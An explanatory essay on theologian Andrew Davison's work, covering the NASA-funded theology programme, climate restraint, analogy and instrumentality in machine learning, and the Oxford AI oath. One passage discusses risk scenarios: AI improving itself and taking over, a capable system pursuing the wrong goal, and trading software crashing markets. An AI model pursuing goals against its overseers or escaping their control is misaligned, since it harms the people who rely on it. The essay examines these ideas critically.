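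NASA had not hired any theologians. It gave the Center of Theological Inquiry a grant in 2015, and its part of the funding ended in 2017, more than four years before the headlines about 24 theologians. According to Full Fact's *NASA hasn’t 'just' hired 24 theologians to study future discovery of aliens*, NASA told another fact-checking site, Check Your Fact, that the Center alone had chosen the researchers and that grant recipients are not NASA's employees or advisers. Lucas Mix, a biologist and priest who took part, also wrote that the Center's director, William Storrar, chose the participants.

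The Center's final report, which NASA (2020) released after a freedom of information request, shows where the number probably came from. NASA's $1.1 million paid for six resident fellowships a year for two years. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on science and religion, added $1.7 million for another six a year and one non-resident fellow. That makes 24 residents, or 25 scholars including the non-resident. The group included philosophers, anthropologists and literary scholars as well as theologians. According to the report, they avoided speculating about alien civilisations and concentrated on current science, which doesn't suggest they were preparing for first contact.

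The reports were right that NASA helped to fund a programme in which Davison took part, but wrong about almost everything else. The Center's report doesn't specify whether NASA or Templeton paid for Davison's fellowship. Leidenhag, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, attended one of the programme's workshops for young scholars in June 2017.

A more serious objection came in 2016, when the Freedom From Religion Foundation, an American group that campaigns for the separation of church and state, asked NASA to withdraw the grant. The foundation accepted that NASA could study how people might react to alien life, but argued that paying a theological institute to do theology broke the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. NASA reviewed the grant, concluded that it was lawful, and let it stand.

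### The origin of life and the climate

As Davison was finishing the astrobiology book, a grant application he had worked on succeeded. In January 2022 Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, would give £10 million to a new Leverhulme Centre for Life in the Universe. Didier Queloz, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering a planet around another sun-like star, was to lead it. The centre brought together astronomers, chemists, zoologists and others, and Davison represented the arts and humanities on its steering committee.

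His job was to plan the centre's arts and humanities programme, especially in philosophy. The job also changed his subject. The book is largely about intelligent aliens, but the centre's scientists study how life of any kind begins, which is much closer to his training in biochemistry. From 2022 to 2024 he was again a visiting fellow at the Princeton institute. The Center of Theological Inquiry credited him with an important part in its partnership with the Leverhulme Centre.

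Davison has written about climate change since at least 2017, when he published a paper on it in a Royal Society journal. In 2022 he became a fellow of UK FIRES, a research programme led from Cambridge by the engineer Julian Allwood. Its researchers argue that new technologies such as carbon capture will arrive too late and on too small a scale, so rich countries should cut emissions with existing technology and by using less energy and material. Many energy researchers are more hopeful about new technology. If Allwood's group is right, people will have to accept limits on flying and on materials such as cement, and they will need reasons for doing so that engineering alone can't provide.

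A theologian might be useful on this question, since Christians have written about self-restraint for centuries. The University of Oxford's *Professor Andrew Davison* lists "restraint and climate change" among his current projects. He and Allwood published the book *Promise the Earth: A Safe Climate in Good Faith* in 2026, two years after Davison left Cambridge.

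## Machine learning in his work, and the move to Oxford

Soon after he started at Cambridge, Davison took part in a series of conferences on artificial intelligence. Computer scientists there used words such as "remember", "create" and "solve" for what their programs did, and humanities scholars liked to point out that a computer doesn't do these things as people do. In an interview for Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, Davison said he had seen a danger that the two groups would talk past each other. The humanities scholars had a point, but the computer scientists weren't using the words in a completely different sense.

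He also said in the interview that plenty of theologians were already working on AI and that he was not an ethicist by training. He wanted to understand what AI is, how it works and how people should talk about it. His two main papers on AI are about machine learning, in which computer systems find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand.

### "Remember" in three senses

Scholastic philosophers distinguish three ways of using one word for two things. The word can have the same sense both times, as "animal" does for a dog and a cat. It can have unrelated senses, as in Davison's example of a dog's bark and a tree's bark. Or it can have different but related senses, which is analogy. A diet, for instance, is called healthy because it helps to keep people healthy.

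In *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy* (2021), Davison offers analogy as a middle way between equating a computer's abilities with human ones and treating them as wholly unrelated. Theologians have a lot of experience with this kind of comparison, because they call both God and human beings wise or merciful while holding that no two things differ more. Davison calls the difference between people and the computers they make a "more mundane case".

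The verb "remember" illustrates the choice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that his mother is ill, and on Friday the chatbot asks after her. "Remember" doesn't seem to have its ordinary human sense here, which would mean that something in the computer looks back on Monday as part of its own past. Nor does it seem to be a pun, with a sense so unrelated that human memory can teach us nothing about the software. The program stored Monday's text and added it to Friday's input, so an earlier conversation affected a later one, which is part of what human memory does. This leaves open whether anything in the computer is aware of recalling Monday.

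In the 2021 paper, Davison draws on Aquinas and two later scholastics, the Italian cardinal Cajetan and the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez, who disagreed about what makes an analogy work. He starts with accounts that stress the speaker's ingenuity. Someone who says that a printer is sulking has spotted a likeness and borrowed a word. He then moves to accounts in which the word fits because of a real connection between the two things, as when people build computers to do some of their remembering. Finally, he considers whether the human and the computer are alike because both depend on something more ultimate. For a Christian that is God, which brings the paper close to the theme of participation in his 2019 book.

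Analogy is useful here mainly because it stops either side from settling the question by definition. It can't show how much of human remembering carries over to a chatbot, since almost any two things are alike in some way. Finding that out takes detailed work on the software. The comparison with God also has a limit. Theologians assume that God is wiser than any creature, but a calculator multiplies far better than the people who designed it. So we can't conclude that a computer has less of an ability than humans just because they made it.

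### The sculptor and the chisel

Davison's second paper, *Tools are for the worker* (2024), argues that machine learning is best understood as an instrument. It came out of a book he was preparing on mediation, or how one thing acts through another. It appeared in an issue of the journal Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences that he introduced with Oliver Dürr and Carmody Grey.

Aquinas distinguished a principal cause, the agent who does something, from an instrumental cause, the thing the agent uses to do it. A sculptor and a chisel both cause a statue. The chisel contributes a hard edge that cuts marble, but that edge could just as easily produce rubble. The marble comes to look like a person because the sculptor guides the chisel. Davison writes that an instrument, by definition, acts only because an agent moves it.

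He told Christ Church that if he could say only one thing, he would say that the sculptor carved the statue. But he likes Aquinas's account partly because it allows that the chisel, in a sense, also produces the statue. Tools let people do things they couldn't do otherwise, and they leave a trace on the result, as a toothed chisel leaves parallel grooves in stone. Davison's remarks elsewhere about bias fit this idea well. If engineers train a face-recognition system mostly on white faces, it will recognise white faces better than others. This trace is harder to spot than a groove, because it may show up only when someone compares the results for thousands of people.

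The title comes from Aquinas, who held that people value a tool for its usefulness to its user. On this view, a company is wrong to make its staff keep pace with its software, because the software should serve the staff.

Davison also argues that responsibility for what an AI does ultimately "comes back to a person." In the discussion printed in Westminster Abbey's *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2025), he imagined an AI weapon killing a civilian. He said nobody could get away with blaming the computer, because a court would ask whether someone had made a mistake or had designed the weapon badly.

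He is right that a tool can't take the blame, but finding the person who should may be harder than he suggests. Later in the same session he said that the best systems are too complicated for anyone to understand. If the designers tested the weapon properly and the officer had good reason to trust it, the death may not be any particular person's fault. A court could still make the manufacturer pay, but a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

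### The Regius chair

On 13 June 2024 the British government announced that the King had approved Davison's nomination as Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford. According to *Appointment of Canon and Regius Professor of Divinity*, he succeeded Graham Ward, one of the leaders of Radical Orthodoxy. Davison took up the chair that September, the same month *Tools are for the worker* came out. In the University of Oxford's announcement, he said he had long wanted to bring together university and church, research and prayer, and that the post did this.

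AI is a fairly small part of his work there. His University of Oxford profile lists six current projects, and only one, on scholastic metaphysics and machine learning, is about AI. Merton College, Oxford announced his inaugural lecture for 15 June 2026. He chose to speak about a thousand years of musical settings of the Creed, a formal summary of Christian belief, with the cathedral choir singing some of them.

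### Drawing a line through the data

Davison gave his fullest public account of AI to students preparing for A-levels, the exams English pupils usually take at 18. They watched a recorded lecture and sent in questions for a live online session that Westminster Abbey held on 5 March 2025.

In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, Davison (2025) began his explanation with a graph of children's heights and weights. A straight line through the points captures the pattern in two numbers, one for its slope and one for how high it sits on the page. Anyone can then use the line, without the data, to estimate that a child 148 cm tall weighs about 52 kg. ChatGPT does something similar, he said, with perhaps 200 billion numbers. He compared them to dials that a computer nudges billions of times until its guesses are good.

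Davison thinks that computers do things that people do by being intelligent, but aren't intelligent themselves. He likes "extended intelligence", one of the names suggested in the early days of the field, because it makes clear that the human being is still the intelligent one.

Fitting a line to data is a fair description of how engineers train these systems, but it is less helpful for understanding what the finished systems can do. Two numbers can describe only a straight line, while billions can encode a procedure for translating French or checking an argument, if that procedure helps to predict the data.

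In May 2024 Davison questioned Justin, a Roman Catholic chatbot that had recently embarrassed its makers by suggesting that a sports drink could be used for a baptism. Davison (2024) reported in *AI-generated theology is not the real thing* that it now gave correct answers about the two wills of Christ and the sainthood of Hildegard of Bingen, and fair ones about Lutherans and Copts. His main complaint was that it classed lying as always sinful. He thought that if a murderer at the door asks whether any women are at home, someone whose sister is in the house should say no, because the man is really asking whether he can kill her.

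He called the performance "immensely impressive" but insisted that AI "cannot understand anything". He told the students that there is nobody there to do the knowing, so his denial doesn't depend on computers giving bad answers.

This is in tension with his 2021 paper, which warned against treating computer and human abilities as completely separate. He could reply that he only denies understanding in the full human sense, but then he would need to explain the lesser sense in which Justin understood what divides Lutherans from Catholics. He begins to do so in the article when he says that training lets a computer "internalise the structure of human thought", which suggests that it has some understanding.

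Davison also finds theological encouragement in machine learning. He thinks it significant that computers can extract so much order from the world, because Christians believe that God made the world meaningful. An atheist can accept the same order without that explanation, so this is more a Christian way of seeing AI than an argument for God. He has gone back to the mathematics he learned as a scientist to follow the subject. He told the students about a "Platonic, mystical moment" he had while watching a video on the singular value decomposition, a method for breaking a table of numbers into simpler parts.

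### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Davison told the students that conscious AI was "a bit of a red herring". He didn't rule it out, but saw no good reason to think it was near, and worried that the idea would distract people from what computers were already doing. He wanted Christians to ask old-fashioned questions about who has a job, whether it pays properly and where the profits go. He mentioned the poorly paid people in developing countries who label training data, and social media companies that use AI to capture attention. He also complained that a publisher kept emailing him for permission to train AI on his books, with a form that had no option to refuse.

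He was less worried than many people about the energy AI uses. He put it at perhaps one or two per cent of all human energy use, and thought that anyone who flies should worry about their flying first.

Davison said it was right for some people to think about whether AI could become conscious, improve itself and take over the world, but he objected to how much attention this gets. He made the same point in a Church Times review in March 2026, where he praised a book on AI and ministry for keeping to the present and wrote that true intelligence or personhood "may never arise".

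Davison's argument is weak because it ties the worst outcomes so closely to consciousness. People who fear losing control of AI mostly fear a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal, which it could do without being aware of anything. Davison himself described a less spectacular disaster in which trading software performs brilliantly many times, then fails and crashes the stock market. If an unconscious program can do that, his doubts about conscious AI give little reason to discount larger catastrophes.

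He said that countries needed to think together about tax, law and training as jobs change, and he raised copyright as a problem, but he didn't propose a particular law. He gave the students no estimate of the risk of human extinction and took no position on whether companies should slow down. No statement by him from 2026 on extinction risk or regulation has been found.

He has, however, joined an attempt to set professional standards. The *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners* names him in the core team of the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI), a network of theologians, engineers and business leaders. The oath is meant to do for AI workers roughly what medical oaths do for doctors. In the public draft, OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, AI workers promise to make their work "governable" and to support human judgement. An accompanying letter adds that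 intelligence doesn't give artificial systems the same moral worth as humans.

A group wrote the letter, and it isn't clear which parts, if any, are Davison's. It refers to "the intelligence of artificial systems", although Davison says such systems don't have intelligence. An oath also relies on the consciences of individual engineers, and according to the letter itself, some of them have much less power than others to change anything or speak out.

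### Two tests from 2026

One student asked whether religion might succumb to AI. Davison answered partly by talking about creativity, which he thinks AI won't displace. He said people train a model on what humans have already made and then ask for more of the same, so generally "AI just stirs the pot". He said AI might still find new connections, and imagined a computer showing what Mozart would have sounded like trying to be Beethoven. He added that he wasn't an expert.

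Fourteen months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's May 2026 report, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

The disproof is hard to describe as more of the same, since nobody had found it before and it can't have been in the model's training data. Davison's exception for new connections might cover it, but much of human mathematics also connects known ideas in new ways. An exception that broad leaves little of his general claim, at least in mathematics, though the disproof doesn't show that he was wrong about music or poetry.

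His account of instruments suggests a better reply, though this is a reconstruction and he hasn't applied the account to this case. Galileo discovered the moons of Jupiter with a telescope, and nobody credits the telescope. In the same way, the people who built and used the model could be the ones who disproved the conjecture. But a sculptor has some idea of the statue before picking up the chisel, whereas the model supplied the argument itself. So the reply may settle who deserves the credit, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from.

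The second test concerns action. Davison told the students that computer systems "don't really do things" and that people do things with them. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved a software project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude. Unlike a chisel, which stops when the sculptor's hand stops, a software agent can keep going for long stretches, running code, reading the error messages and choosing what to try next.

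Davison could also turn to other examples in Aquinas, though this is again a reconstruction. An arrow keeps flying after the archer lets go, towards a target it knows nothing about. A servant carrying out an order works out many of the steps alone, but still counts as an instrument because the goal comes from someone else. Sumner wanted the project in a new language, and Claude had no goal of its own. Davison could therefore say that such an agent chooses the means but never the end.

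That is a reasonable defence, but it depends on the software being like the servant in one way and the arrow in another. The servant can adapt because he understands the order, and he shares the blame if it was a wicked one. Davison wants software to adapt without understanding the order or sharing the blame. Perhaps software agents are like that, but then it is too simple to say that they don't do things. His 2021 treatment seems to fit the word "act" too, since its sense for computers is related to the human one but not the same.

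### "God and the Machine"

Davison's next work on AI will be part of "God and the Machine", a three-year project due to begin in December 2026, for which the University of Oxford has won £1.6 million from the John Templeton Foundation. Lyndon Drake, another member of the Oxford Collaboration's core team, leads the project. The four co-investigators are Davison, Mark Harris, Joshua Hordern and Tim Middleton, and the university has advertised for three more researchers.

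Part of the project will be experiments on how large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, handle theological texts. The university's announcement already describes these models as different in kind from human readers because the models don't take part in the life of the world. The experiments may show how the models' readings differ from human ones, but the results alone can't establish a difference in kind, because that is a philosophical claim.

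The other part will study how AI is changing what people want, what they know and where their political loyalties lie. The announcement calls AI systems tools, as Davison does, but it puts at least as much emphasis on how they affect their users. Aquinas's maxim is about whom a tool should serve, and it is harder to apply when the tool has helped to form the user's wishes than when the user is a sculptor who already knows what to carve.
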